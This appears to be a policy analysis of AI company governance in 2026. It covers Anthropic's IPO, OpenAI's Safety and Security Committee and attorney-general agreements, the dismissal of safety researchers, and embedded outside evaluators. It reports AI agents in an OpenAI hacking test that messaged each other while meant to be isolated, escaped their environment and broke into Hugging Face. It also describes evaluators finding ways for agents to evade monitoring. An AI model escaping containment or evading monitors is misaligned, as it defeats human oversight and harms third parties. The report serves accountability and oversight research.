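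Anthropic has kept to its new position. thezvi interprets the registration statement to mean that the company will accept embedded evaluators whether or not other companies do, but will adopt the rest of the Pacing the Frontier plan only if the whole industry does. The company also told investors that it would lose to its rivals if it didn't use AI to speed up its AI research.

### After the public offering

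Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. The company and its founders sold about 980 million shares at $83 each. Together with a private sale to business partners, the offering raised more than $107 billion, the largest sum in history. The shares closed the first day at $97.17, up 17%, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026).

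The new shareholders have little power over the trust or the founders. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) complained that these shareholders would have "zero voice" and would have to trust seven people to do the right thing. The article also noted that Anthropic mentioned its "Company Purpose" 42 times in a 318-page document, then warned that it could not assure anyone it would achieve that purpose. Lawyers write such warnings to protect a company from lawsuits, so the warning is weak evidence of bad faith. Anthropic also warned that its structure could lead to decisions that conflict with shareholders' financial interests, so an investor who later objects to a costly delay will find it hard to claim surprise.

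Financial pressure can influence the directors without a shareholder vote. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) puts Anthropic's purchase and lease commitments at roughly $895.4 billion, almost entirely for computing. Its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 was $33.24 billion. Anthropic must pay for much of this computing whether or not it is used. But only $69.8 billion falls due within twelve months, and Anthropic had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments before the offering, so it could afford to hold back a model for some months if its directors thought the model was dangerous. A pause of several years would be much harder to survive, because Anthropic can meet the later payments only if its sales keep growing quickly.

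## OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee and the attorneys general

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can stop the company from releasing an AI model, which Anthropic's trust cannot do. The committee belongs to the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the OpenAI business, and an agreement that OpenAI signed with California's attorney general in October 2025 describes its powers. It is not a separate standards board, because its members are directors of the foundation, and nine of the foundation's eleven directors also govern the business the committee oversees.

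### From the 2023 crisis to a committee without Altman

OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023. Tasha McCauley, one of the directors, later testified that at the time they "did not have a high degree of confidence that we were informed" about the company, according to Courthouse News. Altman returned in less than a week, and three directors who focused on the safety of advanced AI lost their seats, Fortune (2024) reported.

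OpenAI set up the committee on 28 May 2024, shortly after the two leaders of its long-term AI risk team left. It named four directors to the committee, including Sam Altman (OpenAI, 2024). Five other employees joined, according to Bloomberg News' *OpenAI Creates Oversight Board Featuring Sam Altman After Dissolving Safety Team* (2024). The committee could only make recommendations to the full board, on which Altman also sat.

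That September OpenAI took its managers off the committee, and Zico Kolter, head of the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair. The Decoder lists the other members as Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of Quora; Paul Nakasone, a retired general; and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony. Managers now had to brief the committee on safety tests for major releases. By February 2025, OpenAI (2025) was describing the committee as able "to delay a release until safety concerns are resolved". The committee therefore had this power before the attorneys general wrote it into their agreements, but until then OpenAI's board could have taken it away without telling anyone.

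### What OpenAI promised the attorneys general

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to become a public benefit corporation that its nonprofit would no longer control. The attorneys general of California and Delaware had a say because they supervise charities. In Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, the attorney general represents the people a charity is meant to help, and OpenAI's stated mission is to benefit "all of humanity". After long negotiations, OpenAI agreed to keep the nonprofit in control of the new corporation. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, set out the terms in a memorandum of understanding dated 27 October 2025. His Delaware counterpart, Kathy Jennings, published similar terms the next day. *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (Delaware Department of Justice, 2025) summarises the Delaware terms.

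The foundation's Class N shares give it the sole right to appoint the business's directors, and it can also remove them. Other shareholders can remove directors with two-thirds of the votes, but no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. On safety and security, the business's directors must "consider only the Mission" and disregard shareholders' financial interests, whereas Anthropic's directors have to balance those interests with the company's mission.

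The memorandum, published by the California Attorney General (2025), confirms that the committee can require safeguards "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems". It can do this even where OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release. In May 2025, Anthropic rewrote one of its rules shortly before it was due to apply. A similar change at OpenAI would not stop the committee from acting, because it can act even when no rule has been broken. This discretion also leaves outsiders without a clear rule for judging the committee if it allows the release of a dangerous model.

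The business must also sign a contract that gives the committee "an effective approval right" over its actions on safety and security. OpenAI has not published that contract or the September 2024 board resolution that defines the committee's authority, so the public cannot tell, for example, whether the committee must approve risky internal tests or only releases.

Two terms limit the overlap between the foundation's board and the business's. The committee's chair may not sit on the business's board, but can attend all its meetings and must receive the information its directors regularly get. Within a year, at least one more foundation director had to serve only on the foundation's board. The rest can serve on both, and the business's own compliance officer helps give them annual training in their separate duties.

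OpenAI also has to keep California's attorney general informed.

| Matter | What OpenAI owes the attorney general |
|---|---|
| A change in who controls the business, a change to its mission, a material cut in the rights of the Class N shares, or a move of either headquarters out of California | 21 days' written notice before the foundation consents |
| A material change to the committee's authority | Advance notice, with no set period |
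| The contract giving the committee its approval right, and any material amendment | A copy, promptly |
| General operations and progress towards the mission | Meetings with foundation directors twice a year and with senior staff of the business every quarter |

The attorney general can hire experts, at the foundation's expense, to review the transactions that require 21 days' notice. But the notice requirement doesn't give the attorney general a veto, so an attorney general who objected would have to persuade OpenAI or go to court.

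The memorandum sets no fines for a breach. It sends disputes to the Superior Court in San Francisco, and neither side can end the memorandum alone. The attorneys general probably get more power from charity law than from the memorandum. *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), by Not For Private Gain, a coalition that had opposed OpenAI's plans, argues that the attorneys general could intervene if the committee failed to halt a dangerous release for commercial reasons. It also quotes Jennings saying that her office is "not shy to go into the courtroom".

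Such a case would be hard to win because the state would have to show why the directors acted as they did. The state would also usually be suing after the release. States can more easily enforce specific duties, such as appointing a second foundation-only director by a certain date.

Experts disagreed about how much OpenAI had conceded. Robert Bartlett, a Stanford law professor, said the deal was meant to give the committee a "pretty active role", according to Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025). Robert Weissman of the campaign group Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory" in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), because he saw no evidence that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the business.

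### The first year

Kolter offered some evidence against Weissman's view in May 2026, when he testified in a lawsuit that Elon Musk, an early backer of OpenAI, had brought against the company and Altman. A jury later decided the case in Altman's favour. Kolter said that the committee had twice "formally requested a delay of models" and that on many other occasions it had delayed a release by asking for more data before its final review. He recalled no pushback from the company.

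This is useful evidence that the committee does more than approve what managers send it. But the public doesn't know which models the committee delayed, for how long, or whether the delays came before or after the 2025 agreement. A request that managers accept is also a weaker test of the committee's power than an order they want to resist, and there is no public record of the committee halting a release over management's objections.

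That summer, OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, when some escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Not For Private Gain (2026) describes the warnings OpenAI had received beforehand. In May, OpenAI staff noticed that agents meant to be isolated were exchanging messages. On 27 June, staff linked suspicious activity to the test but advised that stopping it "was not required". On 4 July, agents crashed an internal server, and three days later OpenAI resumed testing. After the break-in, OpenAI took about a week to realise that its own agents were responsible.

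The committee's remit covers the development of models as well as their release, so it could have asked for stronger safeguards on these tests. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether anyone told the committee about the earlier warnings. OpenAI said afterwards that the committee would oversee the investigation. California's attorney general also opened an investigation.

Not For Private Gain also found no public sign that the foundation had any staff dedicated to overseeing the business. The committee's members work part-time, and the company they oversee has thousands of employees. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified at the Musk trial that the business was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety", and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". He was answering a question about whether the nonprofit did safety research, so this may not be his full view of its duties. But his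 testimony suggests that the committee relies on the business's staff for most of what it knows.

OpenAI had also reorganised the staff who produce that information. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* acknowledges that the change could help, because specialists who work beside the engineers may find it easier to get a problem fixed. But a part-time committee can more easily question a single team with a clear duty to assess danger than several scattered groups.

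### Christiano's appointment and the critics' report card

On 9 September 2026 Paul Christiano, the alignment researcher who had left Anthropic's trust in 2024, joined the foundation's board and the committee. The OpenAI Foundation made him only a non-voting observer on the business's board, so he counted as the second foundation-only director, and OpenAI met its deadline for appointing one about seven weeks early. Christiano remained an adviser to the American government's AI testing centre, but agreed to take no part in the centre's work on OpenAI or in any of its model evaluations.

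In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% in the next year and 15% in the next three. He did not think OpenAI or the rest of the industry was on course to reduce this risk to an acceptable level. He wrote that his decision to join neither endorsed nor criticised OpenAI's safety practices, and that outsiders should judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results".

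A company that wanted a compliant committee would hardly have chosen him. He also has the technical background to challenge a weak safety test. But if the rest of the committee hasn't changed since 2024, three of its five members also govern the business.

The *OpenAI Report Card*, published by critics of the restructuring a year after the agreement, concluded that OpenAI had "met the minimum requirements" for nonprofit control but not the intent, since only two of the eleven foundation directors served only on the foundation's board. It also criticized OpenAI for breaking up safety teams and dropping the word "safety" from its mission statement. The change to the mission statement looks like weaker grounds for saying that OpenAI broke the agreement, because Not For Private Gain, which was also critical of the restructuring, had found a month earlier that OpenAI was complying with its promise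 to keep its mission unchanged.

### Three dismissals and a letter

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, the nonprofit testing group, when it investigated the Hugging Face break-in. Balesni had been asking several companies to commit to keeping their models' written reasoning readable, so that people could check it for signs of dangerous behaviour. Wang had co-led a programme on making the case that a model is safe.

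*The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal story carried by Hindustan Times, reports that OpenAI suspected the three of leaking details of its model designs to an outside safety researcher. Security staff asked them to unlock their personal phones and found that some had set their messages to disappear. A week later the company called them into simultaneous meetings and fired them. Korbak said OpenAI accused him of dealing with a third party "through unsanctioned channels". All three said they never received a written explanation of what they had mishandled.

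Korbak, Wang and Balesni then wrote to the committee and two other OpenAI bodies responsible for overseeing safety. In their letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they denied leaking OpenAI's designs to the press and said they had acted within their jobs as they understood them. Wang, whose access to an executive's inbox the IT department had failed to remove, had opened a sensitive email by accident and reported it within minutes. The three warned that frightened colleagues would stop raising concerns. They asked OpenAI to honor its promise to admit outside assessors, keep its models' reasoning open to monitoring, and write clear rules on how employees may work with outside safety groups.

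OpenAI's research leaders replied on 9 October in a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. They said an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and a serious breach of trust that went beyond what the letter described. They denied that the company had ever dismissed anyone for raising concerns. They also repeated the promise to bring in outside assessors and said the company was finalising contracts with them.

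Outsiders can't settle this dispute, because OpenAI has not said what the further breach was. The company had a legitimate secret to protect. Anthropic also tells its staff not to share model designs with METR, even though it gives METR's people much the same access as employees. But Koch (2026), in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, points out that OpenAI had just promised to share information with evaluators when it fired people who worked closely with them. Both accounts could be partly true, since employees may have broken a secrecy rule while doing work that the company's leaders had encouraged.

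The more important question for the committee is whether it had any say in the dismissals. The memorandum does not mention the hiring or firing of safety staff, and without some rule on this, managers can fire the people the committee needs to hear from. Facebook's privacy order was weak in other ways, but it stopped the company from removing its compliance officers unless a committee of directors agreed. OpenAI's committee could have a similar veto over the removal of the few people who report to it on dangerous models. It could also review any dismissal that might deter others from reporting a risk, though it could hardly approve every dismissal of a researcher.

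### Overlapping boards

Nine directors sit on both the foundation's board and the business's board. The foundation's directors can remove the business's directors, but for these nine that would in practice mean removing themselves. Not For Private Gain argued in 2025 that this power would be "effectively meaningless" if they felt loyal mainly to the business.

Both sets of duties require the directors to put the mission first on safety. This is a real strength of the 2025 agreement, and OpenAI's lawyers could argue that it removes the conflict where it matters most. But a launch date affects revenue as well as safety, and OpenAI has not publicly explained how it separates safety decisions from business ones. A director who has just approved a sales plan for the business will find it hard to forget that plan an hour later at the foundation. Some directors have other ties as well. David Vélez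 and Robin Vince, who joined both boards in July 2026, run companies that are significant OpenAI customers. According to the report card, Altman and D'Angelo own stakes in Cerebras, a chip company that signed a $20 billion contract with OpenAI.

Some financial conflict would remain even without the overlap. The foundation's stake in the business was worth nearly $200 billion by September 2026, and the foundation will receive more shares if the share price rises at least tenfold within fifteen years. Even Kolter and Christiano therefore serve a charity that gains when OpenAI grows quickly.

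The best argument for a committee of directors is speed. Meta's Oversight Board can take more than six months over a standard case, and DeepMind's reviewers never heard about the confidential plans that ended their work. Kolter can attend the meetings where the business plans its launches, and he can delay a launch by asking for more data. An outside board that first had to request documents might finish its review after millions of people had started using the model. Directors who help run the business may also have more influence over its executives than outsiders would.

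However, directors can act quickly only on what they know. The directors who dismissed Altman had a full legal right to information but doubted that they were getting it. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's staff did not understand what their agents were doing, so the committee could not have learned it from them in time.

The committee could also act quickly without overlapping membership. Kolter and Christiano can follow the business's affairs as observers without helping to govern it. The foundation could fill the whole committee with directors in that position, give them full-time staff, and lose little speed. It might struggle to recruit enough qualified people, and executives might speak less freely in front of them. Those drawbacks seem worth accepting for a committee that may have to delay a product worth billions of dollars.

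Independence would not guarantee success either, as OpenAI's directors found in 2023 when they fired Sam Altman as chief executive and he returned within days. But staff and investors would probably accept a few weeks' delay to a release more readily than the loss of their chief executive, so the committee can more realistically use its power to delay releases.

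## Embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026 the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies, and by mid-November both companies had announced agreements. Each company, rather than a standards board, chose its embedded evaluators and set their terms, in private talks with small organisations that can see only what the company permits.

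Earlier outside reviews of both companies often involved testing a model shortly before release or commenting on a company's own report. In March 2026, for instance, METR reviewed an unredacted copy of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 (METR, 2026). Another Anthropic report, on the risks of automating AI research, relied "substantially on non-public evidence", according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. METR could not check all of that evidence because Anthropic had shared only some of it.

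On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive promised in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) to give a team of outsiders "ongoing, employee-like access". The team would check whether Anthropic kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help judge whether its training methods produced models that behaved as intended. Amodei was worried that AI had begun to speed up AI development, and that the agents that broke into Hugging Face could have done far more damage if they had been more capable. Sam Altman made a matching promise for OpenAI the same day, according to thezvi.

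Amodei compared the evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. But a bank does not choose its supervisors and cannot dismiss them. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic later acknowledged the parallel was imperfect.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The National Law Review describes its four layers of control:

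1. The company monitors what its models can do and how they behave, during training and in use.
2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that staff fix the problems it reveals.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator tests the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's directors receives the reports of the internal team and the outsider, and ensures that the company deals with their findings.

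The committee in the fourth layer is the part of the accord closest to a standards board. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee and Anthropic's safety and risk committee could each fill the role. But the signatories did not specify what a committee must do when an evaluator reports a serious danger, or promise to publish the reports.

The accord, which Trump called "morally binding", creates no legal duty, sets no penalty and puts no agency in charge, so a company that ignored it would risk only its reputation. But the signatories wrote that it might make sense to turn the steps into law over time.

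They also left "independent" undefined. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that two developers could both keep the promise with assessments of very different rigour. Her firm sells such assessments and would gain from strict rules on who may do them, but the National Law Review found the same omission.

### The dispute over editorial control

Amodei had said that evaluators should be able to publish their main findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed their "editorial independence" a few days later. But as late as 5 October, both companies were privately seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, two people familiar with the talks told Reuters. The companies feared that evaluators would take trade secrets to competitors. One proposal was to have company employees watch the evaluators at work, and another would have barred evaluators from being embedded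 at one company while working at another.

Anthropic replied that this description did not fit all of its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications, but it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators while they learned how its models worked. OpenAI denied seeking approval over the full text of reports. It said it normally redacted confidential information and let evaluators disclose whether it had made major cuts. One of Reuters' sources said Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had progressed by 8 October.

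The fear of leaks is reasonable. Evaluators see the systems of several competitors, and METR disclosed two security incidents of its own in 2026, though it believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive. But a trade secret can also be evidence of danger.

METR and Redwood Research had already faced this problem when they investigated the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI redacted non-public information from their report. The evaluators also adjusted the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's comments, and said that nothing else important to their conclusions was lost. But they acknowledged that they made some of their decisions because they worried about deterring developers from inviting evaluators after serious incidents. Evaluators who need another invitation have a reason to soften a report even if the company doesn't ask them to.

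### Anthropic's terms

Anthropic announced its arrangements on 15 October, and METR's terms were much better than the earlier talks had suggested. Six METR employees received office space, company hardware and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with a colleague. It withholds customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture, though Clubic reports that it will generally try to share architecture when there is a strong enough reason. The six work apart from the rest of METR, including colleagues with other Anthropic projects.

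METR can publish its views on Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices without approval. Anthropic can require redactions only in narrow categories fixed in advance. If METR thinks a redaction is excessive, it can object publicly without revealing the redacted content.

No other evaluator at Anthropic has these rights yet. The company is setting up three tiers of evaluators. Those in the first tier do narrow investigations and need permission to publish. Those in the second get more information and freedom to publish, and those in the third, which is METR's, also get access like an employee's. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in the first tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic will consider giving it more access and freedom afterwards. A trial period lets the company find out whether an evaluator can keep secrets,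 but it also gives the evaluator a reason to please the company.

In September, Anthropic named Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator, before settling what Faculty could see or how it would report. Faculty's planned work includes testing models and attacking them to find weaknesses.

### OpenAI's terms

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations on 16 November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California had just sued the company, alleging that the Hugging Face break-in was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control".

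Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the largest project whose size is public, in which six people will spend four months examining whether OpenAI's models try to undermine the controls on them and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind such an attempt. METR will look for bad behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a method that trains a model by rewarding successful attempts at a task. Transluce will judge the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will help find and correct problems during training, mainly to benefit OpenAI's researchers.

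OpenAI kept control over the limits of these projects. Apollo can suggest employees to speak to, but OpenAI must approve them. WXPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if anyone else approaches Apollo's team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before a substantive conversation. Apollo can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it another way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal.

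In the article on WXPR's site, Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said talking to employees helps evaluators find their blind spots. She also objected that none of the evaluators can read the company's internal Slack messages. A few weeks earlier, OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers after they worked closely with outside evaluators, which may have made the remaining staff more cautious.

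The table compares the five arrangements with the clearest terms. Goodfire and Faculty have announced less about theirs.

| | METR at Anthropic | SecureBio at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | METR at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose the evaluator | Anthropic | Anthropic | OpenAI | OpenAI | OpenAI |
| Scope | Risks, incidents and company practices | One chapter of a risk report | Whether models undermine controls | One training run | OpenAI's alignment tests |
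| Length | Ongoing | One review | Four months | Unclear | Six weeks |
| Access | Close to that of risk staff | Limited | Agreed models, periods and staff | Model versions and records from that run | A handful of models, selected tests and records |
| Payment | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | None, but OpenAI pays for computing |
| Publication | No company veto | Anthropic must approve | Two reports with Apollo's own conclusions | Unclear | Transluce's own report, with no results on internal-only models |
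| Redaction | Narrow categories; METR may object publicly | Subject to approval | Confidential information, including evidence | Unclear | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
| Duty to answer findings | None reported | None reported | None reported | None reported | None reported |

OpenAI's pilots fall well short of Altman's promise. In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce describes its access as "not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI acknowledged that METR's project was narrower than METR had proposed. It defends the pilots by saying that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Evaluators can ask for more staff and access, but OpenAI decides whether to agree.

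Critics doubt that this is enough. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) argued that OpenAI would not have the final say over so much of a truly independent investigation. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but the published terms support the article's main complaint. On 4 December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that Nightingale's researchers thought the limits could prevent Apollo from reaching a definitive finding.

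### The evaluators' own minimum conditions

Evaluators had set out what they wanted before any of these agreements. The AI Evaluator Forum is a network of evaluators that Transluce founded and chairs, according to Transluce's *Governance*. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) appeared on 18 September, and more than 200 people have signed it, including the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton. The signatories asked for at least five things:

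1. Evaluators should control their own reports, disclose conflicts of interest, and have no significant other business with the company.
2. Each company should embed several organisations with different expertise, and let them report disagreements.
3. Evaluators should publish their methods, findings and terms of access, and speak directly to the company's board. The company should be able to make only time-limited redactions to protect intellectual property, customers, privacy, security or public safety.
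4. Evaluators should have protection from retaliation, including funding that continues after an unflattering report.
5. Evaluators should have the access of senior employees who do similar work, except to data belonging to customers and other third parties.

Evaluators have an interest in these demands, since they benefit from more access and steadier funding. The demands are still a useful test because they are specific enough that a company could clearly fail to meet them.

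METR's arrangement with Anthropic probably meets the first condition, since METR controls its conclusions and Anthropic says evaluators must not depend on it financially. SecureBio does not control its own report. Faculty's independence depends partly on what other business Accenture does with Anthropic. At OpenAI, Transluce is unpaid and controls its report apart from the redactions and the ban on results about internal-only models. Apollo controls its conclusions but does not fully control which evidence it can publish. Goodfire looks more like a contractor than an inspector. The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying it for more than $5 billion, according to thezvi, though Goodfire declined.

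Both companies have brought in several organisations, as the second condition requires, and OpenAI's four cover a good range of alignment questions. Anthropic protects METR against excessive redaction better than OpenAI protects Transluce. OpenAI can ask Transluce to cut "other non-public information" from its report, which is broader than the forum's list, and the ban on results about internal-only models could hide the newest risks. However, Transluce will send its complete findings to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee and can raise concerns with it directly. Transluce will also publish what access it asked for and what OpenAI refused, using the forum's reporting standard, AEF-1.

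None of the announced terms include the protection from retaliation that the fourth condition requires. METR raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, so it is less vulnerable to financial pressure than most evaluators. But a company can also punish an evaluator by not inviting it back, and donations don't prevent that. "They know that it comes at a cost," Rumman Chowdhury, a former American science envoy for AI, told Reuters, referring to evaluators' privileged access.

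METR's arrangement at Anthropic comes close to meeting the fifth condition, but its general exclusion of model architecture goes beyond the forum's exception for other people's data. None of the OpenAI pilots with published terms meets the condition.

### What evaluators found, and what followed

The most detailed trial of embedded evaluation took place before the September pledges. From 21 July to 11 August, one researcher from METR and one from Redwood attacked the system that OpenAI uses to monitor its own AI agents. They had access to internal code, documents and some technical staff, and OpenAI employees accompanied them on site. Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that they found several new ways for agents to escape monitoring or security restrictions. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary.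 The evaluators had agreed not to disclose on their own what OpenAI had redacted.

The exercise gave OpenAI useful warnings. OpenAI said it had since fixed every vulnerability that affected its working safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes, so outsiders have to rely on the company's word. Earlier in the year, METR had also spent three weeks testing Anthropic's monitoring and security systems and found several new weaknesses.

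The Hugging Face investigation produced the most public detail, but its difficulties show why lasting access matters. OpenAI first offered the researchers two days on site, later extended to six. They received a more complete set of the agents' transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps. They had so much material that they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, which they considered much less reliable than human researchers, according to Mother Jones. They praised the access OpenAI eventually gave them. A permanent team could have noticed missing records earlier and might have seen the warning signs before the break-in.

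Since embedding a team at Anthropic in October, METR has published reviews of two sections of the company's August risk report, one on misalignment in high-stakes settings and one on automated AI research. It is too early to say whether the embedded team has changed any decision at Anthropic. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) has since proposed requiring embedded evaluators by law.

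Even with full access, evaluators are limited in what they can establish. Alex Mallen, a researcher at Redwood, said in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is hard to know what test results reveal about a model's behaviour in other settings. It is much easier for an evaluator to prove that a particular safeguard failed than to prove that a company is safe.

### What a board over the evaluators could change

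A standards board could not solve the scientific problem, but it could make several decisions that the companies now make themselves. Choosing evaluators is the least urgent of these, because Anthropic and OpenAI have mostly picked respected ones. The risk is greater in later rounds, when a company can pass over whoever wrote the harshest report. A board could choose from qualified candidates and let the company object only on stated grounds, such as security or a conflict of interest.

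Amodei wanted evaluators to check whether companies keep their safety commitments, but thezvi points out that none of the four evaluators in OpenAI's pilots has that job. Transluce may come closer in 2027, when it plans to study how test results affect release decisions. A board would start by assigning someone to check each important promise the company has published. The evaluators would still need freedom to look for dangers that nobody had thought to make promises about.

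A board could also protect evaluators whose contracts are about to end. The details of Transluce's next project at OpenAI are not final, and METR's second project there depends on the two agreeing on its scope. OpenAI can therefore end or shrink either relationship without dismissing anyone. If a board awarded terms of two or three years that only it could end early, evaluators would have less reason to worry about being invited back. Longer terms would also make evaluators more likely to come to think like the people around them, so the board would need to rotate the teams.

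Only someone who can read a redacted passage can settle a dispute over whether it should have been cut. METR can tell the public that Anthropic cut too much, but readers can't judge the complaint without knowing what is missing. Board members with access to the full and redacted versions could decide which details were real trade secrets and order the company to release the rest. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can already hear such complaints from Transluce, but its members are OpenAI's own directors. An outside board would be more neutral, but it would add to the number of people who could leak the company's secrets.

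The largest gap is in follow-up after evaluators report a problem. A board could set a deadline for the company to respond, then send the evaluators back to check whether its fixes worked. When the Bangladesh Accord's engineers reinspected garment factories, they found that many repairs owners had reported as finished were not. No one outside OpenAI has yet checked whether the monitoring flaws it says it fixed are in fact fixed.

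## Proposals for boards and standards bodies over frontier AI companies

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has given an outside board the power to choose the company's evaluators or to make the company respond to them. Several authors have proposed boards that could have some of these powers over a single company, but since July 2026 politicians and AI companies have focused mostly on plans that would cover the whole industry.

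### Boards for a single company

*How to design an AI ethics board* (2023), an early guide by Jonas Schuett, Anka Reuel and Alexis Carlier, sets out five choices for a company founding a board: its responsibilities, its legal form, its members, how it makes decisions and whether these bind the company, and its resources. The paper offers options instead of one recommended plan and leaves each choice to the company, so a company that wants a weak board can pick the weakest option each time.

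Caputo proposes protecting the staff who test models and warn the directors, such as OpenAI's Preparedness Team and Safety Advisory Group in 2024. The directors would have to ratify appointments to these groups, whereas OpenAI's chief executive only had to consult the directors. Members would be protected from removal, and their money would come from a fund that did not depend on the company's growth.

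Yoshino and Lemos, two members of Meta's Oversight Board, want AI companies to consider outside boards that rule on specific decisions. Such a board would have irrevocable funding, control over its own membership, and members from many parts of the world. It would publish its reasoning, and the company would have to respond publicly to both its binding decisions and its recommendations.

| Question | Caputo's protected safety staff | Yoshino and Lemos's outside board |
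|---|---|---|
| Who appoints? | Management, with the directors' approval | The board controls its own membership |
| Who can remove, and why? | Protection from removal; exact grounds open | Removal only for cause, with fixed, staggered terms |
| Who pays? | A separate fund inside the company | Irrevocable funding; source open |
| Who writes the standard? | Open | An outside standard, or company promises that it cannot change for convenience |
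| Who controls evaluators? | The protected staff do the testing; outside evaluators open | Open |
| What follows a finding? | The company's directors can overrule management | The company obeys binding decisions and answers advice in public |

The industry-wide fund proposed in Just Security would be a better remedy than irrevocable funding, which would not stop a company from paying less next time, as Meta did in 2026.

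Yoshino and Lemos suggest a charter, a constitution or international human rights law as the standard for a board to apply. They cite Suzanne Nossel, another Oversight Board member, who objects that the constitution Anthropic uses to train Claude has no enforcement mechanism and does not recognise the rights of Claude's users. A company would find human rights law hard to rewrite, but that law offers little help in deciding whether a model's defences against theft are good enough, so a board over an AI company would also need technical standards.

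None of these three proposals gives a board the power both to choose outside evaluators and to compel the company to respond to their findings. Caputo's plan and the Oversight Board members' plan would work better together, because protected staff inside the company could tell an outside board about information it would not know to request, such as the cross-check figures that Facebook left out in 2021.

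### Standards boards and licensed private regulators

David Manheim and colleagues argued in *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards* (2024) that simply publishing more auditing standards could do harm, because AI changes quickly and auditors would face a pile of inconsistent documents. They proposed a permanent board to write and update auditing methods, and wanted auditors to examine how companies develop AI as well as the finished product. The proposal mainly addresses who writes the standards. Someone else would still have to make companies accept audits and act on the results, and the board's independence would depend on who appointed, removed and paid its members.

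In *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, the law professor Stavros Gadinis (2026) presents accounting as one model for appointing and funding a standards board. He recounts how the profession's own bodies began writing international accounting standards in 1973 and ran the process as a club for about 25 years. The SEC refused to recognise the rules unless the club changed. From 2001 the standard-setters worked full-time, gave up their ties to accounting firms and drew salaries from a foundation they did not control. In 2009 a group of regulators gained a veto over who could join the board, but no other power over it. Gadinis wants a written standard for AI developers, with auditors checking that each developer has followed it.

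His history is a good argument for the design, but it also shows how much the accountants' board depended on governments. The board became independent under pressure from the SEC, and companies must follow its standards because more than 140 jurisdictions require them to.

Dean Ball's *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) relies on an incentive instead. It proposes that governments license private regulators, which would write standards and certify developers that chose to join. A certified developer would be protected from lawsuits over harm that its customers caused by misusing its models. It could lose that protection if it broke the rules, and a negligent private regulator could lose its licence. The plan covers standards, evaluators and penalties, but says less about who should sit on a private regulator's board or how secure their jobs should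 be. Developers might also shop for the most lenient regulator able to keep its licence, and people harmed by misuse would lose one route to compensation.

### From Hassabis's proposal to the Standards Authority

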